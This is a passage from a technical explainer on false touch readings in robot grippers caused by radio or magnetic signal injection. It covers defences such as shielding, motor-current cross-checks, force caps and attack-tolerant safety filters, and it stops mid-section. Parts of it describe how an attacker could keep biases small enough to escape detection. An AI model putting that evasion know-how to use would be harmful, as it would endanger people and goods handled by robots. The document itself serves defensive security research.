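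The low exposure rating may not last. Hudson and colleagues suggest setting the grip according to an item's weight, which would probably save most of the boxes that are now crushed. It would also make each grip more sensitive to false readings. A 200 g box with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs about 2 N per finger, so a 5 N grip would normally hold it easily. If the sensor read 4.2 N too high, the actual grip would be only 0.8 N and the box would fall. Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027.

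## Can a robot tell that its touch readings are false?

A robot could probably catch large errors in its touch readings, but errors just big enough to make it drop a delicate object are much harder to notice. Manufacturers can make the sensor harder to bias, and a controller can compare the touch reading with a signal the attacker hasn't changed, such as the current in the gripper's motor. The 2026 attack studies suggest both kinds of defence but report no tests of either, so most of the evidence comes from other sensors and from robot hands that were not under attack.

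### Defences at the sensor

Wang and colleagues list six changes that would make a tactile sensor harder to bias by radio. They conclude that the changes significantly reduce the risk, but they don't report testing any of them. The table adds a seventh, the dummy circuit, and shows where researchers have tested each idea or something close to it, though none of those tests involved a robot's tactile sensor.

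| Defence | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Metal around a part that has to bend | Webcam |
| Differential circuit | Extra wiring and careful matching | Heart-device lead |
| Radio-frequency filter | Bulky parts and some added noise | Bluetooth headset |
| Stronger excitation | More power and a wider voltage range | No test reported |
| Randomised excitation | Many more samples per reading | Simple sensors, switched on and off |
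| Randomised scan timing | More complicated scanning | A related method, on motion sensors |
| Dummy circuit | A second, matched circuit | Load cells and microphones |

Shielding encloses the circuit in metal, which blocks radio waves. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), report that in the 2013 experiments on microphones and heart devices, even a shield with large gaps weakened the injected signal by 40 decibels, a factor of 10,000 in power. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker with the same transmitter would have to be about 100 times closer, for example 3 cm away instead of 3 m, although the square law is unreliable at such short range. Tactile sensors are difficult to shield because their electrodes lie just under the surface that touches the object. Aluminium and copper shields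 also do not protect against magnets, because steady magnetic fields pass through them.

A differential circuit measures the voltage between two matched wires. Interference that raises the voltage on both wires equally cancels out, while the touch signal remains because it differs between them. In the 2013 experiments, this weakened the injected signal by up to 30 decibels, about the limit that a 3% mismatch between the wires would set. An attacker could still inject a false signal, but would need up to roughly a thousand times the power. Magnetic sensors already subtract neighbouring readings in much the same way, but a nearby magnet can still falsify the result.

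Filters have to come before the amplifier, because the steady offset forms inside the amplifier. Wang and colleagues warn that simple filters often fail at radio frequencies, so the sensor needs filters designed for those frequencies. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite designs that cut the offset by a factor of up to 12.5. The largest reduction would bring the error that made the robot hand squeeze a plastic bottle down from 22 N to about 1.8 N. That error would probably not damage the bottle, but it would still crush the example box, which can only withstand errors below 0.9 N.

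The next two defences change the excitation, the voltage the sensor applies to each row of its grid. In a resistive grid, doubling this voltage doubles the touch signal but leaves the radio-induced offset about the same. Once the software corrects for the stronger signal, a false force of 1 N becomes about 0.5 N.

Randomising the excitation is more promising. If the voltage varies in a way the attacker can't predict, real touch signals follow the variation, but injected ones don't. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a version by Zhang and Rasmussen (a different Zhang from the *PhantomTac* team) that switches a sensor on and off in a secret order. For each reading, the circuit takes n pairs of samples, one with the sensor on and one with it off, and a secret random bit decides the order within each pair. The "off" samples should all be close to zero.

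A steady false signal shows up in the first "off" sample. To avoid detection, an attacker has to guess all n bits correctly, and the chance of that is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten pairs. But ten pairs require 20 samples per reading, so a grid that spends 1 millisecond on each row would need 20,000 samples a second from every column. The method doesn't help against magnets, because switching off a magnetic detector removes the false signal along with the real one.

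Randomising the scan timing is less effective. An attacker will find it harder to place a false contact on a chosen row or to imitate slip, but can still bias every row with a continuous radio signal.

*Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) describes adding a dummy circuit that matches the real one but has no sensing element, so it picks up interference but not force. If the dummy's output changes, something is interfering, and the system can use the change to correct the real reading.

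The researchers' example of the danger was a tyre pump, which works much like a force-holding gripper because it keeps pumping until the measured pressure reaches a target. When interference made the reading too high, one pump stopped at 25 psi instead of 29.5, and when interference made the reading too low, it continued to 36 psi. The researchers tested the dummy circuit on load cells and microphones, where it detected the interference and corrected much of the error.

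A load cell needs only one dummy. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) notes that the approach becomes costly and complex for camera chips, which have millions of pixels. Tactile grids fall in between, with dozens or hundreds of sensing points. Since the points in a column share an amplifier, one dummy column might be enough for a whole grid, but this is an untested guess.

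### Comparing touch with the motor

Most of these defences do not protect against magnets, so Zhang and colleagues propose checking the touch readings against signals from the motor. When a gripper touches an object, the motor draws more current, the torque at the joints rises, and the fingers slow down. The controller would keep a short record of both and accept a rise in force as real contact only if the motor signals changed too.

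In the trial where the robot dropped the box, a magnetic tag created a false contact. When the touch reading reached its target, the fingers should still have been moving freely, with the motor current at its usual level for closing on air. A controller that checked the reading against finger movement and motor current could have rejected it and kept closing the fingers.

A hidden contact produces the opposite pattern. The current rises and the fingers slow down because they have met the box, but the sensor reports little or no force. The controller can use the current and finger speed to detect the contact and stop adding force. In the trial that crushed the box, the extra 2.5 seconds of squeezing would have allowed about 125 such checks at 50 readings a second.

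A single mismatch shouldn't trigger an alarm, because both signals are noisy and a motor draws extra current when it starts to move. Zhang and colleagues suggest acting only when the disagreement lasts for several readings in a row. The controller could then ignore the touch reading or switch to a more cautious mode. Waiting for five readings would add only about 0.09 N to the grip on average, because in a normal run the grip took about 1.5 seconds to rise from first contact to 1.3 N.

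Zhang and colleagues don't give an alarm threshold. The right one depends mainly on how accurately the motor signals reveal the grip force.

### How well does motor current track force?

In *Current as Touch*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do without tactile sensors on two robot hands. They recorded the motor current, joint positions and true contact force, then fitted a simple model to predict the force from the current and positions. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.10 N on Unitree's Dex3 hand and 0.17 N on the LEAP Hand, a low-cost research hand.

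Motor current also provided enough information to protect fragile objects. Two people remotely controlled the LEAP Hand to stack foam cups. When the hand only copied their movements, it deformed 43% of the novice's cups and 25% of the more practised user's. When a model used motor current to adjust the grip, the hand deformed none, but it failed to grasp 7% of the novice's cups and 3% of the other user's. When the same kind of model did not use current, the rate of failed grasps was above 70% for both users.

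The link between current and force is imperfect, partly because of friction in the gears. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but friction changes how much of it reaches the fingertip. While the fingers are closing, friction works against the motor. Once they stop, it can act in either direction, so

fingertip force = motor force ± friction.

Suppose the motor current corresponds to a force of 1.5 N at the fingertip, and friction can resist up to 0.4 N. While the fingers close slowly, the true force is about 1.1 N. When they are still, it could be from 1.1 to 1.9 N, a 0.8 N spread as wide as the whole safe grip range for tofu. The cross-check will therefore probably work better while the gripper is closing than during a long hold, when finger speed provides no information either.

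Ma and colleagues list other sources of error, including slack between gear teeth, tension in the cables that move the fingers, and drift as the hardware warms up or wears. A model can learn the effects that repeat on a particular robot, but not random ones. The contact position matters too, because torque is force multiplied by distance from the joint. If the force is calculated for a contact 5 cm from the joint but the object touches the finger at 4 cm, the true force is 25% higher than the estimate.

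Motor current is usually less informative about shear. The LEAP Hand is an exception because it has motors that move its fingers sideways, and these draw more current as the load gets heavier. Ma and colleagues had the hand hold a bottle while water was poured in. With 250 g of water, the hand held the bottle steadily in all 12 trials when its policy used motor current, but in only 2 of 12 without it. A simple two-finger gripper has no sideways motors, so it couldn't check a false shear reading this way.

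A light touch by a heavy arm is also hard to check. A 1.5 N push at the hand, 40 cm from the shoulder, changes the shoulder torque by 0.6 newton-metres (N·m). Holding a 3 kg arm level takes about 5.9 N·m if its centre of mass is 20 cm from the shoulder. A 10% error in accounting for the arm's weight would be enough to hide contact with the vase in Zhang and colleagues' other experiment.

### How large an error could go unnoticed?

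Suppose the controller can estimate the grip force on the example box from motor current to within 0.5 N. This margin is larger than the typical error on either hand, to allow for wear and friction. The controller raises the alarm when the touch reading differs from the estimate by more than 0.5 N. A lower threshold would sometimes cause false alarms.

If the current estimate is exact, the disagreement equals the bias. A bias of −0.9 N, enough to bring the box to the point of damage, then sets off the alarm. The alarm goes off when the true force passes 0.5 N, well below the box's limit of 2.2 N, because a sensor that can't report negative forces still shows zero at that point.

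A bias of just +0.32 N makes the robot drop the box, and the check does not detect biases between +0.32 and +0.5 N.

The estimate may also be wrong in the same direction as the touch reading, which hides part of the bias. If the touch reading has bias b and the current estimate has error e, the two differ by b − e.

| Bias b | Final grip without a check | Alarm if the estimate is exact? | Alarm if the estimate is 0.5 N off in the same direction? |
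|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 N | 0.9 N: the box falls | No | No |
| +0.7 N | 0.6 N: the box falls | Yes | No |
| +1.1 N | 0.2 N: the box falls | Yes | Yes |
| −0.4 N | 1.7 N: the grip holds | No | No |
| −0.9 N | 2.2 N: the box is about to crush | Yes | No |
| −1.1 N | 2.4 N: the gripper crushes the box | Yes | Yes |

In the worst case, the check can miss a bias as large as the alarm threshold plus the error in the estimate. The threshold must be at least as large as that error to avoid false alarms, so the largest bias it can miss is about twice the error, or 1 N here.

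Setting the target force at the midpoint, 1.59 N, would help. Every harmful bias would then be larger than 0.6 N, so a check with an exact estimate would catch them all. The estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.3 N to cover the worst case as well.

More generally, the error must be less than a quarter of the width of the safe range, or 0.2 N for tofu. If three times the typical error is a fair maximum, the Dex3 hand (0.3 N) would be barely accurate enough for the box but not for the tofu, and the LEAP Hand (0.5 N) would not be accurate enough for either. This is optimistic because it ignores the tactile sensor's ordinary errors, which reached 0.5 N in Han's tests.

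Some attacks are easier to catch. A radio signal that starts after the grip has settled must bias the reading by more than 1.02 N to make the robot drop the box, and a bias that large would trigger the alarm even in the worst case. A sensor stuck at zero would also trigger the alarm once the true grip force passed 1 N, well before the box was damaged.

### Could an attacker avoid the checks?

Wang and colleagues doubt that simple anomaly detection, which looks for unusual readings, would stop their attack, because an attacker can keep the false readings believable. An error of 0.4 N, enough to drop the example box, would hardly look unusual.

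One suggested check is the shape of the contact. The radio signal used in the attack tends to affect a whole row of the sensor grid, while a small round object presses on a compact patch. A stripe of force across the sensor would therefore be suspicious when the robot is grasping a blueberry.

This seems a good check for small objects, but it has gaps. A flat box may press on every row, so extra force spread over the whole grid would look normal. An under-reading might look like a lighter touch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can target particular columns if those columns respond differently to the signal. Three of their 15 sensors had no grid suitable for this check. A small magnet may be even harder to detect, since its field is concentrated in one place.

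Cameras also can't check every task, since a robot may be working out of view or identifying a material by feel. Motor current helps when the contact is out of view, but it is much less useful for identifying materials, since two materials can need the same grip force and still have different textures.

Wang and colleagues mention active probing as a possible safeguard, in which the robot makes a small movement and checks whether the reading changes as it should. Opening the fingers would expose a steady radio signal that makes the sensor read too high, because the sensor would still register contact after the fingers let go. But the robot can't open its fingers while carrying a box. Closing them slightly is safer but reveals less, because a reading with a constant bias still rises by the right amount, and a magnet's false force also grows as the finger approaches the magnet.

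An attacker might also interfere with several sensors at once, for example by blinding the camera while falsifying touch. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an attack that defeated a common method of combining motion sensors, so extra sensors don't guarantee safety. They also describe an improved method that detected false data by checking whether the readings fit the physical relationship between the measured quantities. Comparing touch with motor current relies on the same principle.

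To fool a check that compares touch with motor current, an attacker would have to change both signals by matching amounts. A thin magnet on a parcel is unlikely to do this. If the motor is ten times as far from the magnet as the tactile sensor is, the field at the motor is about a thousand times weaker. Radio is a greater concern, because Wang and colleagues could disturb several tactile sensors at once and cite earlier attacks on the signals that drive servo motors. They didn't test whether one transmitter could produce a consistent error in both touch and motor current. Doing so looks considerably harder than biasing touch alone, especially while the hand is moving.

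A disagreement also doesn't show which signal is wrong, as Tu and colleagues point out about redundant sensors in general. A stiff gearbox can raise the motor current without any contact, which looks like an attack that hides contact. If a robot makes 1,000 grasps a day and 0.1% of them cause a false alarm, staff will see about one false alarm a day. Real attacks would probably be far rarer, so staff might start ignoring the alarms or raise the threshold until small biases go undetected.

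Machine learning might reduce the false alarms, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen warn that classifiers trained to spot attacks can themselves raise false alarms and miss precisely made signals. Kong and colleagues suggest training tactile models on examples of attacks, but leave this to future work.

None of these checks is reliable if an intruder controls the robot's computer, because the intruder could also falsify the motor current readings or switch the checks off. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (Ueda and Blevins, 2024) helps to show that some data tampering can't be detected from the tampered channel alone. The motor current readings therefore add the most protection if they go to a separate controller that the intruder can't alter.

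## Which limits still hold when the reading is false?

Cross-checks can miss small errors, so a robot also needs protection that works even when they find nothing wrong. A safety envelope is a set of limits on force, speed, energy or position that apply regardless of the tactile sensor's reading. It protects against crushing much better than against dropping. A motor that can't press harder than 5 N won't crush anything that withstands 5 N, but few designs can guarantee that a gripper presses hard enough to keep hold of an object.

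| Limit | Crushing | Dropping | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on motor current or torque | Limits it | No help, and a low cap causes drops | No effect |
| Mechanical force limiter | Limits it | Some help | No effect |
| Compliant fingers | Delay it | Some help | No effect |
| Limit on closing speed | Delays it | No help | No effect |
| Low carrying height | No help | No help | Weakens the impact |
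| Routes away from people | No help | No help | Fewer people in danger |
| Padded container | Some help | No help | Weakens the impact |
| Sealed container | Limits it if rigid | No help | Keeps the contents in |

### Capping the motor

A cap on motor current can stop a gripper that keeps tightening because its tactile sensor reads zero. *Nori A3* (2026) describes a low-cost two-armed robot whose stall detector limits grip force by capping the gripper's current. The cap belongs in the motor's own drive because an intruder could raise a limit stored in the grasping software.

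Caps suit sturdy objects better than fragile ones. *Online Elasticity Estimation and Material Sorting Using Standard Robot Grippers* (2024) gives a measured relationship for the Robotiq 2F-85, a two-finger industrial gripper:

F = 87.6i³ − 216.0i² + 191.4i + 0.18,

where F is the force in newtons and i is the motor current in amperes. The full 1 A gives about 63 N, and half of that current still gives 53 N. At 0.1 A the gripper presses with 17 N, almost eight times the force that crushes the example box. Protecting the box would take a cap of about 0.011 A, and at such a low current a little extra friction in the gears could stop the fingers altogether.

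The same current can also produce different forces. In the gripper that *Hoi!* (2025) describes, the force depends on how far the fingers are open and on an efficiency that changes with the load. The researchers had to calibrate it by gripping a force sensor at several loads.

Even a perfectly accurate force limit can't suit every object. Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas (2026), in *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit*, simulated a gripper carrying blocks of various sizes and stiffnesses. With a fixed limit of 5 N, it carried 94% of the blocks but damaged 65%. Lowering the limit to 2.5 N reduced the share damaged to 17%, but also reduced the share carried to 84%.

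### Gripping without a tactile sensor

Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas propose a limit that adapts to the object and uses no tactile sensor, so falsified touch can't affect it. Their controller reads only the position of the jaw and the effort of its motor. It limits strain, the fraction by which the grip compresses a fruit, because strain predicts damage better than force does. For a fruit of diameter D and stiffness k, the force that produces a strain ε is

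F = εkD.

The gap between the jaws at first contact gives D. The controller first assumes the fruit is as soft as the softest in the crop and presses gently. It then works out a better value of k from the jaw's movement and presses a little harder if that value allows. Finally, it holds the jaw in position while the arm moves.

In simulation, this method carried 92% of the blocks within the gripper's working range and damaged 0.3%. Real tomatoes were harder to carry without damage. With a strain limit of 12%, the gripper carried the fruit in all 16 grasps, but it marked cherry tomatoes in 1 of 10 grasps and medium tomatoes in 3 of 6. A fixed 10 N grip marked cherry tomatoes in 8 of 10 grasps and medium tomatoes in 3 of 6. A strain limit of 3% left no marks, but the gripper dropped the medium tomatoes every time.

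A robot with tactile sensors could also hold its fingers in position once the grip has settled, so a false reading that began later would have no effect. But the grip then couldn't respond to a changing load, which is why Feng and colleagues' robot failed at pouring when they froze its grip.

However, motor effort is a crude measure of grip force. On the real gripper, moving the jaw through empty air took about as much effort as a 4 N grip, so the controller has to subtract that effort before it can estimate the force. A cap on raw motor effort low enough to protect the example box would stop the jaw before it reached the box.

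### Closing slowly

Without a tactile sensor, the controller detects contact only when the motor's effort rises clearly above its usual noise, and the jaw keeps closing in the meantime. During a delay t, the force grows by

extra force = kvt,

where v is the closing speed. Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas require ten consecutive readings, which take 0.2 seconds. On a firm tomato with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, that delay adds 2 N at 1 mm/s but only 0.4 N at 0.2 mm/s. In their simulations, the total force at detection was 1.2–1.7 N at the lower speed and 4.5 N at the higher one. Damage rose from 0.3% to 38%.

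Even the slow version leaves little room for tofu, which had an upper limit of 1.3 N in Han's tests.

A speed limit alone won't keep the fingers from crushing the object if the sensor is stuck at zero. It only gives a current cap or a cross-check more time to act. It also slows the robot. The simulated grasps took 50 seconds on average, and the jaw spent 40 of those seconds closing through empty air. A camera could remove most of that delay by letting the jaw start close to the object.

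### Parts that give way

A mechanical force limiter needs neither a sensor nor software. A slip clutch, for example, disconnects the motor above a set torque. Some experimental grippers instead use folded, origami-like structures whose resistance levels off as they bend, while a spring's keeps rising. Where the resistance is level, closing the fingers too far or opening them slightly barely changes the force on the object. This gives some protection against false readings that would make the robot crush or drop it.

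The gripper in *Adaptive and Multi-object Grasping via Deformable Origami Modules* (2025) uses this effect to hold several objects at once, adjusting only how far it closes. In demonstrations for *Origami-Inspired Soft Gripper with Tunable Constant Force Output* (2025), soft grippers held an egg, a piece of chocolate and a balloon, while a rigid gripper without precise force control crushed its object. The protection has limits. The design largely determines the force, so the researchers used a softer material for light objects than for heavy, hard ones. The force also rises again once the structure has bent as far as it can.

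Ordinary flexible fingers protect less than they seem to. When a finger of stiffness k_f presses on an object of stiffness k, both give way, and their combined stiffness is

k × k_f / (k + k_f).

A flexible finger limits the force only if something also limits how far the fingers can close. An overripe tomato with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a finger with a stiffness of 500 N/m have a combined stiffness of 400 N/m, so closing 1 mm too far adds 0.4 N instead of the 2 N that a rigid finger would add. But a controller with a false reading of zero won't stop after 1 mm, and after 5 mm the flexible finger has also added 2 N.

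In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a gripper with 3D-printed fingers that bend when they press on an object still crushed a berry and dented a drinks can. When the robot ignored force, it picked berries successfully in none of 15 attempts. When it generated 32 possible movements at each step and chose the one with the most suitable predicted force, it succeeded in 11 of 15.

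### Making a fall less harmful

If the sensor reads too high and the gripper lets go, carrying the object low and using padding to stop it over a longer distance can still limit the harm. The average stopping force is roughly the object's weight multiplied by h/d, where h is the height of the fall and d is the stopping distance. A 20 g vial that falls 1 m and stops within 1 mm experiences about 200 N. Padding that stops it over 1 cm reduces the force to about 20 N, and also lowering the carrying height to 10 cm reduces it to about 2 N.

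A sealed outer container keeps the contents in if the vial breaks. If the container is rigid, it also prevents crushing, because the robot grips the container instead of the vial. The extra weight raises F_min, but F_max usually rises far more. For hazardous liquids and powders, a sealed container is probably the best of these measures, since it helps with both kinds of false reading and doesn't require anyone to detect the attack.

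Keeping the robot's route away from people reduces the number who could be hurt when something breaks. This works in a laboratory or a warehouse, but not for a care robot, which has to touch people. Such a robot needs a force cap that protects the person, but that cap may be too high to protect objects. The 140 N limit for hand contact in safety guidance is more than 60 times the force that crushes the example box.

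### How accurate does a substitute have to be?

A robot could also ignore its tactile sensor and control its grip with an independent estimate of the force, for example from motor current. Suppose that this estimate is never wrong by more than e. If the controller holds the estimated force at F_c, the true force may be anywhere from F_c − e to F_c + e. Both ends have to lie within the safe grip range, so

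F_min + e ≤ F_c ≤ F_max − e.

A suitable commanded force exists only if

2e ≤ F_max − F_min.

For the example box and an error of 0.5 N, the commanded force must lie between 1.48 and 1.70 N. That whole range is above the 1.3 N at which the controller normally stops closing, so the robot would have to squeeze harder than usual to be sure of holding the box.

If the box weighs 200 g and everything else stays the same, F_min doubles to 1.96 N and the safe range shrinks from 1.22 N to 0.24 N. The estimate requires a range of at least 1 N, so the commanded force would have to be both above 2.46 N and below 1.70 N, which is impossible. With this estimate, the heaviest box the robot could be sure of holding safely weighs about 122 g.

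This condition allows twice as much error as a cross-check that must catch every harmful bias, but it is still hard to meet for delicate objects.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of estimating force on the same flexible gripper. The first uses a wrist-mounted camera to film the fingers and a neural network to estimate the force from how they bend. The second uses a linear formula to convert motor current into force. Across three test recordings, the camera method was off by 0.91 N on average and the current method by 4.20 N. The current method often indicated a substantial force when there was almost none. Ma and colleagues got much better results from motor current, perhaps because they also used joint positions and worked with different hardware.

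| Independent estimate | Error e | Safe range needed, 2e |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current, Dex3 hand | 0.3 N | 0.6 N |
| Motor current, LEAP Hand | 0.5 N | 1.0 N |
| Camera filming flexible fingers | 0.91 N on average | More than 1.8 N |
| Motor current, straight-line formula | 4.20 N on average | More than 8.4 N |

The errors for the Dex3 and LEAP hands are rough maximums. Only the Dex3 estimate would be accurate enough for tofu, which has a safe range of 0.8 N, but both estimates would be accurate enough for the example box. Neither method Chen and colleagues tested would be accurate enough for either object, though both would probably be adequate for the sturdy warehouse items that Hudson and colleagues' robot grips at 80 N.

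A force/torque sensor could also provide an independent estimate of the grip. *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026) combines one with specially shaped fingers to find the lightest grip that holds, using a gripper with only coarse position control. Falsifying a separate tactile sensor wouldn't affect this estimate, but an attacker might still bias the force/torque sensor itself, since Tu and colleagues showed that radio signals can disturb load cells.

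### A box that is too heavy for the estimate

The designer of a robot that has to carry the 200 g box can still widen the safe range. Pads with twice the friction would bring F_min back down to 0.98 N, and broader pads might raise F_max by spreading the force. The tomato trials illustrate how much friction matters. Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas calculate that carrying a 170 g tomato at a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 8 N, close to the force at which marks appeared.

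A mechanical limiter could replace the estimate, but its inaccuracy would then count as e. For the 200 g box, the limiter would have to hold the force at 2.08 N to within 0.12 N, or about 6%. This seems hard to achieve with a soft part that wears and ages.

Otherwise, the robot can rule out crushing or dropping, but not both. Keeping the estimated force at 1.70 N or below would protect the box from crushing, but the true force could be as low as 1.2 N and the box might fall. The robot would then have to carry it low, over padding. For a glass vial in a rigid container, a grip firm enough to rule out a drop makes more sense, because the container can take the extra force and a drop is the greater danger.

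### Control barrier functions

The limits so far are fixed in advance. Control barrier functions offer a more flexible kind of limit, with a mathematical proof that the system stays safe. A control barrier function, h, is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For crushing, a natural choice is

h = F_max − F,

which is the remaining margin. For dropping, it is h = F − F_min.

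A safety filter sits between the controller and the motor and checks each command against the condition

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it on. If not, the filter substitutes the closest command that does. With γ = 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth at each step, so it never becomes negative.

When the true force on the example box is 1.3 N, the margin is 0.9 N and the grip can tighten by at most 0.09 N in the next step. At 2.1 N, it can tighten by only 0.01 N. Even if the controller keeps commanding more force, the grip force approaches 2.2 N without exceeding it.

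*Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems* (2019) applies this method to gripping, to stop objects slipping and to keep a robot hand's fingers from overextending or rolling too far. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Adaptive Safe Robotic Grasping with Tactile Sensing* that this design had no upper limit on force, and they add one.

Researchers tested four filters on a Shadow robot hand holding a wooden cube, a plastic cylinder, an aluminium part and a thin piece of laboratory glassware weighing 15 g, deliberately commanding forces outside the permitted range. With the basic filter, the force exceeded the upper limit on all four objects because the filter's model of the contact was imperfect. On the glassware, it exceeded the 2.5 N limit by about 0.35 N. The other three filters, designed to cope with such modelling errors, kept the force within the limits.

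### Why a false reading defeats the filter

The proof assumes that the filter knows the true force. If the reading has a bias b, the filter uses F + b in place of F, so it guarantees only that

F_min − b ≤ F ≤ F_max − b.

If the sensor under-reads by 1 N, the upper limit on the actual force applied to the example box rises from 2.2 to 3.2 N, and the filter lets the gripper crush the box. If the sensor over-reads by 0.4 N, the lower limit falls from 0.98 to 0.58 N, and the filter lets the box slip.

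The filter can cause a drop by itself. If a bias of +1.3 N begins when the true force is 1.3 N, the reported force is 2.6 N. To bring that down to 2.2 N, the filter loosens the grip until the true force is 0.9 N, and the box falls.

Kim and colleagues measured force with magnetic tactile sensors, 17 in each fingertip. They didn't test an attack, but Zhang and colleagues used a small magnet to falsify readings from sensors of this general type. Filters that tolerate modelling errors might not help. A designer could add a margin for false readings, but one thin magnet added 4.2 N, more than three times the width of the example box's safe range.

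### Restoring the guarantee with spare sensors

Some newer filters allow for an attacker who controls an unknown subset of the sensors. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) studies systems with p sensors, where an attacker can make up to s of them report any value. The attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. The results apply to linear systems, where the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the command.

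For every group of p − s sensors, the filter computes which system states are consistent with that group's recent readings. At least one group contains no falsified sensor, so the true state is always among the candidates. The filter then permits only commands that are safe for all the candidate states.

The number of candidates depends on how much redundancy the system has:

- If the system could still work out its state after losing any 2s sensors, only the true state remains.
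- If it could do so after losing any s sensors but not 2s, a finite number of candidates remain. Tan, Ong and colleagues call this a severe attack.
- If losing s sensors could leave the state undetermined, there may be infinitely many candidates, and the attack may be impossible to detect.

In the severe case, a designer can sometimes prove before the system runs that certain limits will hold under every attack that falsifies fewer than half the sensors. The proof works only for limits on quantities that the attacker can't make uncertain. In a simulated vehicle with two sensors for each position and speed, one false sensor could leave the vehicle's position uncertain but not its speed, because speed can also be calculated from the other position readings. A speed limit was therefore safe from any single false sensor.

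To enforce a position limit, the filter had to rely on readings collected during the run. With three of the eight sensors falsified, it found four possible starting states and kept the vehicle within its limits for all four. It had to examine 56 groups of sensors, and the researchers warn that the method may become too slow for large systems.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) extended the method to noisy sensors and tested it on a real drone that had to stay inside a square 6 m across. They falsified one of its position signals by freezing it, scaling it, shifting it or adding random noise. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in every case except random noise. With the new filter, it returned to the square and stayed there.

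The drone's spare signals were exact software copies of the originals, so the experiment tested the filter's logic but not whether two real sensors would agree closely enough. The proof assumes the filter can always find a command that is safe for every candidate. When the filter couldn't find one, the software commanded zero velocity. A gripper has no such obvious fallback, since stopping the fingers doesn't guarantee the grip is safe.

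*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to represent the barrier function for nonlinear systems. The method runs one estimator for each possible attack, without the sensors that attack would affect, and looks for a command that is safe according to all the estimators. If there is none, it uses further estimators, each leaving out the sensors of two possible attacks, to identify and discard misleading estimates.

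The method requires a complete list of possible attacks, and enough sensors to track the system even without those affected by any two of the attacks. It guarantees only a high probability of safety. In simulation, the method steered a mobile robot past a pedestrian despite a falsified satellite-navigation reading, while a robot with an ordinary neural barrier function hit the pedestrian. It also kept one simulated spacecraft at a safe distance from another.

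A different kind of sensor can help identify which sensor is giving false readings. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) simulates a delivery drone with two navigation units and a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. For each unit's position estimate, the software uses a map to calculate what the lidar should detect, and rejects the estimate if the actual scan doesn't match. It rejected an estimate that was wrong by 20 m, even when the attacker had also added a false obstacle to the scan. The method assumes that an attacker can falsify only a narrow slice of the scan.

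### Could a gripper use these filters?

Nobody appears to have tested any of these attack-tolerant filters on a gripper. The main obstacle is the lack of accurate, independent force measurements.

Suppose a gripper holding the example box has a touch reading of 1.3 N and a motor-current estimate of 2.3 N, and one of them is false. If the other is exact, loosening the grip by 0.1–0.32 N is safe whichever is right. But if the current estimate can also be off by 0.5 N, the true force might be as high as 2.8 N. The gripper would then have to loosen by 0.6 N to rule out crushing the box, and loosening that much would drop the box if the touch reading were right.

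A third independent measurement would help, because the controller could use the median of the three. If only one value is false, the median is at least as accurate as the worse of the two genuine measurements. But the median's error still has to satisfy the 2e condition. If an attacker falsifies touch and the genuine measurements come from motor current and a camera as accurate as the one Chen and colleagues used, the error could easily exceed 0.9 N, which is too much for the example box.

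Adding more tactile sensors of the same type would help less, because Wang and colleagues could disturb several at once with one radio signal.

Contact is also harder to predict than flight. Engineers can measure a drone's response to commands in advance, but a gripper has to press on an object to measure its stiffness. The forces also change abruptly when the object touches a finger or slips. Computing time is a smaller problem, because with three sensors and one under attack, there are only three groups to check.

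With today's force estimates, an attack-tolerant filter would probably give delicate objects little protection beyond that of a well-chosen force cap. The filter looks more promising for the arm that carries the gripper, because sensors in the arm's joints already measure their positions accurately and the arm's movements are easier to model.

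## What should a robot do when it no longer trusts its touch?

A robot arm that detects a fault can usually stop safely, but a gripper holding an object has no single safe state. Releasing drops the load, tightening may crush it, and cutting the power may release the grip or lock it in place, depending on the gripper. The best response depends on what the robot is holding and how much the false reading has changed the grip.

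### When the power goes off

Many electric grippers keep holding their load when they lose power. The motor moves the fingers through a screw or gear, and friction stops the fingers from pushing it backwards. Zimmer's *Installation and Operating Instructions* (2021) describes a lock that keeps a two-jaw gripper closed on its workpiece when power fails, for example after an emergency stop. Robotiq, which makes the 2F-85, builds self-locking into all its grippers because a falling object could injure someone nearby or break.

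Other grippers let go when stopped. Denso warns that its electric gripper loses its gripping force in an emergency stop or a power failure, and tells users to guard against falling workpieces. An emergency stop could therefore make one gripper drop a vial that another would keep holding.

A locked gripper is dangerous if its fingers have closed on a person. IAI America's *PCON-CY User Manual* explains how to free an object from a locked gripper without power. On the two-finger type, someone has to turn a screw with a flat-head screwdriver or remove a finger attachment. On the three-finger type, only the second method works. The grippers in SMC's *Electric Actuators* have a manual override for the same purpose. Pressing the emergency stop on such a gripper could leave a hand trapped until somebody found the manual release.

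A designer can also use a spring that closes the fingers when the power fails. The holding force then doesn't depend on the motor or the touch reading, but the same spring has to suit every object the robot carries.

### Freezing the fingers

A robot that still has power has more choices, of which the simplest is to freeze the position of its fingers. The grip force then stays at

F = kd,

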